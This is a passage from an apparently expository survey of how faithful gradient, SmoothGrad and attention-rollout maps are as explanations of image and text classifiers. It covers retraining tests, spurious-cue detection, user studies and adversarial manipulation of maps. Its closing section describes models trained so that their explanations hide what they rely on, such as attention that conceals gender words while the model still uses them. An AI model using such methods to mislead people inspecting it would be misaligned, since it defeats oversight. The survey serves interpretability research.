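Squaring a single map brought only a small gain, so ignoring the sign explains only a small part of SmoothGrad-Squared's lead. Averaging over noisy copies must also contribute. The average of the squares shows where the network responds strongly to any kind of change, with less speckle than a single gradient. VarGrad's similar results are expected, since Hooker and colleagues found that the average gradient was small for many images. They describe why both methods succeed as an open question.

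The shape of the removed area may also matter. In the example images, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps much more easily than a solid hole. A map could score well because its high values form solid regions, even if its ranking within the object were wrong.

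The reverse experiment, in which Hooker and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked 10% of the pixels and retrained, fits this explanation. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.6% with a random tenth of the pixels, 63.3% with SmoothGrad-Squared's and 53.4% with VarGrad's. A random tenth gives a coarse view of the whole scene, while a tenth clustered in one area may show only part of the object. On Birdsnap, however, accuracy was 55.3% with SmoothGrad-Squared's tenth and only 37.2% with a random tenth, so its ranking does contain information about where the birds are.

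### The retrained network is a different network

ROAR makes its maps from one network and tests them on retrained ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the removed pixels were uninformative or the remaining ones contain the same information.

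This goes wrong for the dog classifier that relies on grass. A faithful map highlights the grass, which ROAR removes. The new network learns to recognise the dogs, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map scores poorly. ROAR measures how much information about the label is in a map's top pixels but not in the rest of the image, and a network may use other information instead.

An artificial dataset from the same paper illustrates the difference. Each example has 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, and a strong shared noise term affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues trained a linear model and then removed features in what they consider the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started removing the four informative features. They take this as proof that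 deletion without retraining gives the wrong answer.

But the 12 other features are useful to a linear model because they contain the shared noise, which the model can subtract from the four informative features. Removing them breaks this correction, so the original model fails, whereas a retrained model can correct for the noise using the four features alone. Deletion therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on the 12 features, even though, as ROAR showed, they contain no information about the label. The deletion result is the relevant one for finding out what a particular model uses, provided that the altered inputs don't cause the failure by themselves.

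### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced a different comparison, called DiffROAR. One network is trained on images that keep only the highest-ranked share of their pixels, and another on images that keep only an equal share of the lowest-ranked pixels. The score is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the lowest-ranked pixels were more useful than the highest-ranked ones. The paper ranked pixels by the absolute value of the gradient.

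The results depended on the data and the network. For simple fully connected networks, scores were positive on SVHN, a set of house number photos, but about zero on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, scores were negative whenever less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. Scores were also poor for three other convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10.

Adversarially trained networks did much better. Adversarial training alters each image within a small limit to cause as much error as possible, and teaches the network to classify it correctly anyway. The gradients of these networks scored positively on all four datasets, and stronger adversarial training raised the scores further. A gradient map may therefore deserve more trust on one network than on another with the same architecture. Shah and colleagues point out that DiffROAR shares ROAR's main weakness,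 which is the assumption that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original.

### Images with a known answer

To avoid that assumption, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew what the network needed. Each image stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image and is unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half the images. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the line pattern almost never changed their predictions.

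A map of what determined the label should highlight only the digit, but the gradient maps of standard networks also highlighted the line pattern. In a second version of the dataset, where the digit was always on top, the maps highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of the line pattern "feature leakage", meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

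Suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the label, and all the others are zero. The score $S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, but its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the rest, whichever position holds the evidence. Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks with one hidden layer. On a similar dataset with slight noise, the network that best separates the classes has equally large gradients at every position where evidence could occur. Networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way in their experiments.

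The gradient correctly measures sensitivity here, because putting a 1 in any of the five positions would change the score. The error is to read the map as a record of what each position contributed to the score. In the ten-number example, multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem, because the empty positions are zero. BlockMNIST's line pattern isn't zero, however, and SmoothGrad leaked there at all three noise levels tested. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation also leaked.

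Covering small patches and measuring the change in output also highlighted the line pattern, which is surprising if the pattern doesn't matter. Blanking the patterns left the predicted label unchanged, but the pattern may still have affected the score. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond such images. In the shortcut tests by Bastings and colleagues, gradient length identified the decisive tokens in BERT almost every time, although there too the researchers already knew which tokens were decisive. A user with a new kind of model would need to build a similar test for it.

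### When the faithfulness score is the problem

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined how much the scores depend on the tester's choices. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and ran deletion tests with four ways of removing a patch. Three replaced the patch with black, with white or with the lowest intensity in the image. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch, so it needs no replacement value.

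The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout is a class-specific version of rollout that includes gradients, and HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM.

| Ranking | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
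| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat a random ranking by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best methods beat random by 0.176. The black value was far outside the range of the real scans, so the patches probably disrupted the model wherever they were placed. The random ranking's score of 0.355 is close to one third, the score a model would get by dividing its confidence evenly among the three classes from the start. Someone who tested only with black patches could have concluded that none of the maps was any good.

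Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of the methods changes with the replacement. The evidence for this is weak for the top two methods, because their confidence intervals overlap in every column. The paper also gives two deletion scores for GMAR under attention masking, 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another, so small differences between methods deserve little weight. The change in the distance from random is much larger than these uncertainties.

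Deletion tests also favour class-specific maps over Attention Rollout, because the tests measure confidence in a single class. To make the comparison fairer, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Gradient Attention Rollout's deletion score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as plain rollout's 0.413, so most of its lead had come from information about the class. Plain rollout still did clearly better than the random baseline (0.512), but no better than the last layer's attention alone (0.407).

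The averaging may disadvantage some methods, since Grad-CAM's score went from 0.336 to 0.475, well behind rollout. The model was also right on only 57% of the test scans. The test is still valid, because a faithful map should reflect a weak model as well as a strong one, but the methods might rank differently on a stronger model.

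## The three methods compared on the same transformers

Studies of relevance maps usually use different networks, images and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. Nishankar and colleagues avoided this by computing all three kinds of map for one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds an exact outline of the object to ImageNet pictures. ViT-B/16 was the only one of their eight networks that worked with Attention Rollout, because ResNet-50 has no attention matrices and the other six have no CLS token.

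| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing Game (higher is better, random point 0.61) | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Share of relevance on the object (higher is better, random map 0.18) | 0.30 | 0.40 | Not computed |
| Max-Sensitivity (lower is steadier) | 2.692 | 0.699 | 0.090 |
| Sparseness (higher is more concentrated) | 0.640 | 0.406 | 0.126 |
| Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | −0.050 | −0.034 | −0.120 |
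| Faithfulness Correlation (higher is better) | −0.027 | −0.004 | −0.023 |

SmoothGrad was best at finding the object and Attention Rollout was the steadiest, but none of the three methods looks faithful. All of these results need careful interpretation.

### Finding the object

In the Pointing Game, a map scores a hit if its highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box around the object. These boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so even a random point usually hits. The plain gradient and rollout barely beat a random point, but SmoothGrad clearly does. SmoothGrad also beats the plain gradient on all seven other networks, and this is one of the few statistically significant differences in the benchmark.

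The share of relevance inside the object's exact outline is a stricter measure. SmoothGrad raised it from 0.30 to 0.40, so most of the relevance still fell outside the object.

Neither score is evidence of what the model used. A map that always marked the middle would do well in the Pointing Game because most objects are near the centre. Such a map can even do better than chance on a test that involves the model. *There is More to Attention* includes a fixed central blob as a baseline in a patch-removal test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. The blob scored 1.26 and a random map 0.02, though real methods reached about 8.

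### Steady because it is flat

Max-Sensitivity measures the largest change in a map when the picture is changed slightly, which this benchmark does three times. Rollout's score of 0.090 was the best of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16. But a map that gave every pixel the same score, whatever the picture, would be perfectly steady and useless, and Rollout's sparseness of 0.126 shows that it comes fairly close to this. Sparseness is 0 for a completely even map and approaches 1 when a single pixel has all the relevance. A map would get 0.126 if half its pixels scored 1.67 times as much as the other half.

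Nishankar and colleagues did not compute how much of rollout's relevance is on the object, but its sparseness also limits that share. The sparseness measure is based on the Gini index, a measure of inequality. If it is the standard index, a region's share of the relevance can exceed its share of the picture by at most 0.126, or 12.6 percentage points. The objects cover 18% of the picture on average, so rollout could put at most about 31% of its relevance on them, even if every object pixel outranked every background pixel. At best, it would match the plain gradient and fall well short of SmoothGrad.

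A flat map can still rank the pixels well. RISE covers random parts of the picture thousands of times and scores each pixel by how high the class probability tends to be when that pixel is visible. Its maps for ViT-B/16 were even flatter than rollout's, with a sparseness of 0.023, but RISE scored 0.73 in the Pointing Game and had the highest Faithfulness Estimate of any method on that network. Rollout's flatness is therefore less of a problem than its near-random Pointing Game score.

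### The two faithfulness scores

Faithfulness Correlation blanks a random set of pixels and measures the drop in the output. It repeats this 20 times and correlates the drops with the total relevance of each set. With the default setting, each set had 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture. Random sets this small and scattered have nearly the same total relevance and hardly affect the output, so there is little variation to correlate. The average scores for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, while the scores of single pictures had a standard deviation of about 0.23.

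The methods did not differ significantly on this measure (p = 0.57). The test covered the eleven methods that work on all eight networks, which include the plain gradient and SmoothGrad but not rollout. Rollout's value of −0.023 is as close to zero as the others.

The Faithfulness Estimate blanks pixels in batches of 448, following the map's ranking, and correlates each batch's relevance with the drop in output it causes. All three methods had negative scores on ViT-B/16, which taken literally means that higher-ranked batches caused slightly smaller drops. This is weak evidence against the maps. The differences between methods narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), and the same method could score well on one network and badly on another. The benchmark also used absolute values, so a pixel that counts against the class can rank as high as one that counts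 for it, even though blanking it raises the output.

SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient in the Pointing Game on all eight networks, but had a lower Faithfulness Estimate on six. In this benchmark, then, its success at finding objects came with no matching gain in faithfulness. The Faithfulness Estimate is so noisy, however, that this result doesn't show that averaging makes maps less faithful.

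### Sample sizes and running times

According to the paper, every score is based on 1,000 pictures, but some look as if they came from fewer. For three of the other networks (PVT-v2, MobileViT and the smaller EfficientViT), all 33 Pointing Game scores are an even number of hundredths. This would be very unlikely with 1,000 pictures, but it would always happen with 50.

The scores for ViT-B/16 don't have this pattern. If they came from 1,000 pictures, a Pointing Game score near 0.65 would have a standard error of 0.015. With 100 pictures, the standard error would be 0.05, and the plain gradient and rollout would be indistinguishable from a random point. SmoothGrad's lead of 0.20 would remain clear in either case.

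The benchmark's running times are a poor guide to how much computation each method needs. Averaged over the eight networks, a SmoothGrad map took 20.9 milliseconds and a plain gradient took 31.9. SmoothGrad computes a gradient for every noisy copy, so it can't really take less time than a single gradient. VarGrad, which needs the same noisy gradients, took 40.4 milliseconds. Start-up time or other overhead probably distorts these figures.

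The paper also omits SmoothGrad's noise level and number of copies. The team ran the gradient methods in the Captum library, so if they kept Captum's defaults, each SmoothGrad map averaged only five copies. More copies might have improved SmoothGrad's scores.

Rollout took 41.0 milliseconds on ViT-B/16, longer than the plain gradient's average, even though rollout needs no backward pass. *There is More to Attention* reports more plausible timings for the same architecture, with 11 milliseconds for rollout and 32 for Grad-CAM, which needs a backward pass.

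### Rollout on factory images

Rollout did much better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026). This study trained a small vision transformer to recognise nine defect patterns in wafer maps, which are 64 by 64 grids showing which chips on a silicon wafer failed. It compared rollout with Grad-CAM, which weights each feature map of a late layer by its average gradient, sums the maps and sets negative values to zero. The deletion and insertion scores below are all for the same transformer and the same 198 test images.

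| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| Random | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.818 |

Rollout clearly found pixels that mattered to this model. Its lead over Grad-CAM means less, because the Grad-CAM maps may have been empty. The wafer study applied Grad-CAM to the transformer's last layer. Nishankar and colleagues point out that when a classifier uses only the CLS token, no gradient reaches the patch tokens in the last layer's output, so they used the input to the last block instead. If the wafer study used the output, its Grad-CAM maps gave no basis for ranking pixels, which would explain why Grad-CAM scored like a random order. The only Grad-CAM map the wafer study shows for this transformer is blank.

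Multiplying the layers' attention matrices helped here. Rollout's deletion score averaged 0.211 over three training runs, compared with 0.367 for the last layer's attention alone. But in the breast MRI tests by Poolpol and colleagues, rollout did no better than the last layer.

The result depends on how the test removes pixels. Zero means "background" in a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero erases a failed chip without making the input very unusual. When the study blurred the pixels instead, rollout's deletion score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and the three other networks, explained with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.559 and 0.700. Blurring may leave enough of a compact defect for the model to recognise, which would worsen the score of a map that marks the defect precisely. Without a random ranking for the blurred version, it's unclear whether rollout still beat chance.

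The order reversed on MVTec, a set of photographs of manufactured products. Rollout on a vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.770, while Grad-CAM scored between 0.413 and 0.671 on the three other networks. The networks differed as well as the maps, and a network whose confidence drops quickly when pixels are removed will get a low score with almost any ranking of pixels. On the transformer, rollout did better than the last layer's attention (0.857) but worse than RISE (0.656).

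Blanking pixels is also an awkward test for this task. The networks only had to tell good products from defective ones, and all 200 test photographs had defects. A blank patch on a product may itself look like a defect and keep the probability of "defective" high, even if the map ranks the pixels well.

Rollout's maps nevertheless overlapped the real defects more than the Grad-CAM maps from the three other networks did. The intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by the map and the defect by their combined area, was 0.244 for rollout and at most 0.141 for Grad-CAM. Rollout did worse than Grad-CAM on the deletion test, so at least one of these two scores must be a poor measure of what the model used.

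### Pictures with one class and with two

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, tested rollout on ViT-B/16 against a class-specific method based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). They removed an image's 196 patches one at a time, once from highest-ranked to lowest and once in reverse, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A random ranking scores zero on average.

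| Pictures | Rollout | LRP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.269 | 0.340 | 0.072 |
| VOC, two classes | 0.148 | 0.403 | 0.255 |
| COCO, two classes | 0.181 | 0.398 | 0.218 |

Rollout's ImageNet score is well above zero, so its maps contain information about what this kind of transformer uses, despite the method's negative Faithfulness Estimate in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues.

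Rollout falls much further behind on pictures with two classes. An obvious explanation is that its map is the same for every class. Removing a cat's patches does little to lower the score for "dog", so rollout does worse on the test if it ranks both animals' patches near the top.

The details partly support this. Rollout's score was lower on VOC than on ImageNet, while LRP's was higher, so the two-class pictures were not harder for every method. About three quarters of the gap between the two methods on VOC came from the test that removes the highest-ranked patches first, where mixing two objects should worsen the score most. The area under the curve in that test was 0.714 for rollout and 0.520 for LRP.

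But objects in VOC and COCO are also often smaller and further from the centre than those in ImageNet, which could hurt a diffuse map even if each picture had only one object. On COCO, rollout also overlapped the target object slightly better than LRP did, with an IoU of 0.133 against 0.116, although a class-blind map should be worse at this. The IoU may be misleading here because it penalises maps that mark only part of an object, as LRP's tended to do. About 43% of the area LRP marked was on the right object, compared with 33% for rollout.

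A closer test would change only whether the method uses the class. *There is More to Attention* comes close with two versions of its own method, RFEM, which filters each head's attention separately. The class-specific version first multiplies each attention weight by its gradient for the class. The table gives both versions' scores on a removal test that compares the two removal orders, where higher is better, and on an ordinary deletion test, where lower is better.

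| Pictures | Removal test, without class | With class | Deletion, without class | With class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.05 | 8.33 | Not reported | Not reported |
| MexCulture (single buildings) | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.323 | 0.282 |
| SALICON (several objects) | 0.075 | 0.30 | 0.323 | 0.321 |

On the removal test, adding class information hardly changed the score for ImageNet but quadrupled it for scenes with several objects, as we would expect from class blindness. The deletion scores show the opposite pattern, with a clear gain for single buildings and almost none for the crowded scenes. Besides class information, gradients bring in the value vectors and the effect of later layers, which could help on any picture.

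Poolpol and colleagues averaged a gradient-based version of rollout over all classes, which keeps the gradients but discards the class information. This removed most of its lead over plain rollout. Together with the results on two-class pictures, this makes class blindness the most likely main cause of the wider gap, but it can't be the only cause unless it also explains the small gap on ImageNet. Averaging the LRP maps over the two classes in each VOC picture would test this directly. If class blindness is the cause, LRP's lead should shrink to roughly its size on ImageNet.

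### Smoothing attention maps

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies also works for attention maps. In 2024, Hu and colleagues proposed adding noise to a picture, removing the noise with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic images), and averaging the attention maps of several such copies. The denoising step addresses a weakness of SmoothGrad, whose noisy copies can look unlike anything in the training data.

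Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* tried to replicate the results. They altered 4,276 ImageNet pictures by at most 8 brightness steps out of 255, choosing the changes to mislead the network, and measured how well each map separated the object from the background. The table gives the mean IoU for object and background under this attack.

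| Map | ViT, unsmoothed | ViT, smoothed | DeiT, unsmoothed | DeiT, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Rollout | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

DeiT has nearly the same architecture as ViT but a different training procedure. Smoothing improved rollout on ViT but not on DeiT, and it improved the class-specific method by Chefer and colleagues on both. Kurek and colleagues suggest that smoothing mainly helps methods that use gradients, but this doesn't explain why rollout, which doesn't use them, improved on ViT.

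Averaging probably contributed little to the gain, since each map combined only two copies. Without an attack, rollout on ViT scored 0.60, so smoothing mostly restored what the attack had taken away. The simplest explanation is that the diffusion model removed the attack from the picture. The experiment doesn't show whether smoothing improves rollout on ordinary photographs, and it measures agreement with the object's outline, not faithfulness. Smoothing also increased the time needed to process the whole set with rollout on ViT from 57 minutes to just over ten hours.

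The replication was only partly successful. Kurek and colleagues had to rebuild most of the experiments because the published code covered only a demonstration, and their scores for the unsmoothed methods were often lower than the original ones. They also found that the gaps between methods in the original results are, oddly, the same for every network and dataset in all but two entries.

Hu and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee that their maps are faithful. Their definition requires that a small change to the picture leaves the map's top-ranked parts and the model's prediction nearly the same. The replication team points out that this defines robustness rather than faithfulness. A map that never changed would meet the condition on ranking. The team could not verify either of the two theorems it examined, and it proposed corrections. One correction seems to contain an error,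 because it sets an upper limit on the noise where its proof derives a lower limit.

### From images to language

These rankings may not hold for language models, where the maps are affected by rollout's bias towards the first token, how each token's gradient is pooled, and how much noise SmoothGrad adds to the embeddings.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared only rollout and the gradient, and only as averages over many texts. Planting shortcut tokens, as Bastings and colleagues did, would allow a fairer comparison of all three methods on individual texts.

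## Using a map to find what drove a decision

A hospital plans to use a network that estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. An engineer notices that many training images labelled "pre-puberty" have the same hospital tag in a corner, and suspects that the network has learned to recognise the tag instead of the bones. The tag would then be a spurious cue, which predicts the label in the training data but has no medical connection to it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) created this situation by pasting an "MGH" tag onto the pre-puberty X-rays before training.

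The engineer can check the suspicion in four steps:

1. Make maps of X-rays that contain the tag, using the score for "pre-puberty".
2. If the maps highlight the tag, make a prediction that could turn out wrong, such as "adding the tag will make the network answer 'pre-puberty'".
3. Paste the tag onto X-rays that lack it and that the network assigns to other classes. Count how many change to "pre-puberty".
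4. Paste a different mark of the same size onto the same X-rays, as a control.

The first step needs images that contain the cue. Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows on images in which a patch marked the sheep. The network then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake could not show the cause, because the patch was not in the picture.

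Suppose adding the tag changes the network's answer to "pre-puberty" on 720 of 800 X-rays (90%), but adding the control mark does so on only 24 (3%). The network is then responding to the tag and not just to clutter in the corner. Adebayo and colleagues call the share for the tag, here 0.9, the spurious score. They counted a model as relying on a cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

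Removing the tag from pre-puberty X-rays is a weaker test. If the bones alone are enough for the right answer, the label will stay the same even if the network also uses the tag.

The evidence comes from the edits, because a map can highlight the tag even when the tag doesn't affect the network's output. The 2022 study compared maps of tagged images with an ideal map that marks only the tag. It used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

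| Images | Gradient, model uses tag | Gradient, normal model | SmoothGrad, model uses tag | SmoothGrad, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dog photographs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The scores for the two kinds of model are close, and for gradient maps of dogs, the normal model's maps look more like the tag than the other model's do. Someone with only one model could not tell from such a map which kind it was. This may be because tags have sharp edges, which can appear in a gradient map even when the network is untrained.

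If the edits confirm the suspicion, the next step is to repair the model and measure the result. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), correcting an ordinary chest X-ray classifier moved its heat map from medical devices to clinically relevant areas. Accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, is stronger evidence for the method. The correction raised a small vision transformer's worst-group accuracy on this dataset from 67.1% to 89.1%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, so a model that relies on the background scores poorly.

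### Which faults show up in a map

In an earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested maps on several kinds of fault. They trained a convolutional network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. Without the animals, the network still distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds.

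The maps did reflect this fault. Compared with an ideal map that puts all relevance on the background, gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.62 and SmoothGrad maps 0.63. But the score depends on the choice of ideal map. VarGrad scored 0.075 against this ideal map and 0.98 against a second one that weighted the background by VarGrad's own map of the empty scene. A single similarity score is therefore weak evidence that one method detects a cue better than another.

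Wrong labels were harder to find. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with its map under the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little sign of the error.

Testing with images from the wrong dataset showed that maps can look alike even when they rank pixels very differently. The team made maps of Fashion-MNIST clothing images with a network trained on them and with one trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps looked similar, with an SSIM of 0.70, because both showed the garment. But the rank correlation between their pixels was 0.001, so their rankings of which pixels mattered were almost unrelated. The test for the fourth fault, accidentally reset weights, repeated the randomisation test.

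### Cues that nobody suspects

The engineer in the example already suspected the tag. Otherwise, the engineer might look only at X-rays without tags, where the map has no tag to highlight. In the 2022 study, gradient maps of untagged hand X-rays from models that used the tag had an SSIM of 0.37 with those from normal models. For SmoothGrad maps, the SSIM was 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown cue.

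By their own scale, these values mean only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. But a user normally has just one model and cannot tell from its map that the cause is a tag. Two normal models trained from different random starting points might also differ this much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective for unknown cues after all. Even if a statistical comparison can separate two sets of maps, a person must still notice the problem and identify the cue.

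Some cues are hard to see even for someone who knows about them. All the tested methods worked poorly when the cue was a blurred background. The 2022 paper also mentions a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. That cue may affect the whole image, and readers cannot identify it from a heat map that shows only where the network is sensitive.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for unknown cues inside the network instead of in the pixels. It splits a layer's activations into directions that may correspond to concepts, then uses gradients on held-out images to find directions that may represent spurious cues, without needing labels for those cues. Suppressing the candidate concepts substantially improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Here too, the gradients only identify candidates, and measuring the change in accuracy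 after suppressing them is the test.

### What people do with the maps

In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and rated whether they would recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models.

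The plain gradient and SmoothGrad may therefore have helped, although some participants still recommended the faulty model. For the other faults, participants rejected the model mostly because its predicted labels were wrong, not because of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be specific to dog breeds, because people can often see that a breed label is wrong.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, including a control group that saw only predictions. In half of the conditions, participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The study also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, and influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation on the same scale.

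| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad users rated the faulty model one point lower than the control group did, so the maps seem to have made them more cautious. But their rating of 3 was still the middle of the scale, and a warning did not lower it further. Only people given both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV tests a named concept directly, which is closer to the engineer's experiment with the tag than to reading a heat map.

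Asking people whether they like or trust a map tells us less about what drove a decision, because their answers measure the map's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), for example, 65 graduate students saw gradient maps from networks trained in different ways and rated whether each map gave enough information and made them trust the classification.

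In a more demanding test, people predict what the model will do. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses this design with curves and heat maps, and controls how much of each heat map covers the part of the curve that determines the class. Participants first learn from feedback on their guesses, then predict the classes of new curves without feedback. The study can therefore vary faithfulness and measure understanding separately.

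Fel also measured how well people predict a classifier's answers after a short training phase. One experiment with 242 participants used a biased classifier whose answers were hard to predict from prior knowledge alone. Fel reports that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions, so a bad map can be worse than no map. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, a review by Galinkin (2022), cites experiments in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were wrong or random.

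### Small changes to the input

Maps can also mislead when someone has tampered with the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for invisibly small changes to an image that would alter its map but keep the predicted label. They tested 512 ImageNet photographs. In one picture of a lorry, the map's highlights moved to a cloud above it, although the network still recognised the lorry.

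Random changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel were enough to push more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels out of the top 1,000 on average, though the overall shape of the maps changed little. The exact ranking of pixels in a single gradient map therefore deserves little weight, even when nobody has tampered with the image.

Ghorbani and colleagues also defend the gradient because it correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and the altered image. The maps differ because that sensitivity differs. This is a good reply to the charge that the method is broken, but it doesn't help a doctor who wants one explanation for two images that look the same.

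In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered images so that their maps resembled a chosen target, while keeping all the class scores nearly constant. For example, they gave a photograph of a dog the map of a cat. This worked for six kinds of map, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

They trace the problem to curvature. Images with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score.

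A score with two inputs, $S = \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, shows the effect. At $(0.1, 0)$ the score is 0.1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, so the map assigns all the relevance to $x_1$. At $(0, 0.1)$ the score is the same, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$ and all the relevance goes to $x_2$. The gradient turns 90 degrees between these points, which are 0.16 apart along the circle of equal scores. On a circle with a radius of 10, which has a hundredth of the curvature, moving the same distance would turn the gradient by less than one degree.

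Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the change in the direction of the gradient is at most the largest curvature times the distance along the surface. For a ReLU network the curvature is unlimited at the kinks. They therefore replace each ReLU, only when computing the map, with the smooth function

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta x}\right),$$

which has a rounded corner. The bound on the curvature shrinks in proportion to $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ to around 1 largely recovered the original maps from manipulated images. SmoothGrad had the same effect as its noise level rose, in line with the robustness bound for averaged gradients. Replacing the ReLUs takes much less computation, because it needs only one backward pass.

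An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but both defences made this much harder. As with SmoothGrad, the smoothed map describes a smoother model than the one in use.

### Models trained to hide what they use

A developer who controls the training has more freedom to manipulate explanations than someone who can only alter an input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows in theory that training can change a model's explanations arbitrarily while its answers on real data stay the same. This is possible because real images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the model's outputs on them don't determine its derivatives in directions that lead away from them.

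Suppose two inputs are always equal in real data. The scores $S = x_1$ and $S = x_2$ then agree on every real example, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which real data vary, which is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for both scores. This is harder for photographs, because the user has to estimate those directions.

Attention maps have a similar weakness. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models with a penalty for attending to chosen words. One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a strong clue. The penalty cut the share of a BiLSTM's attention on words that reveal gender from 50.3% to 0.08%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Accuracy was about 93% without access to those words, so the model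 still appeared to use them.

Participants in a study believed that such models did not rely on gender. But hiding a model's reliance on the important words was not always possible. When these words made up almost half the text, a simple model without a recurrent encoder fell to chance accuracy under the strongest penalty.

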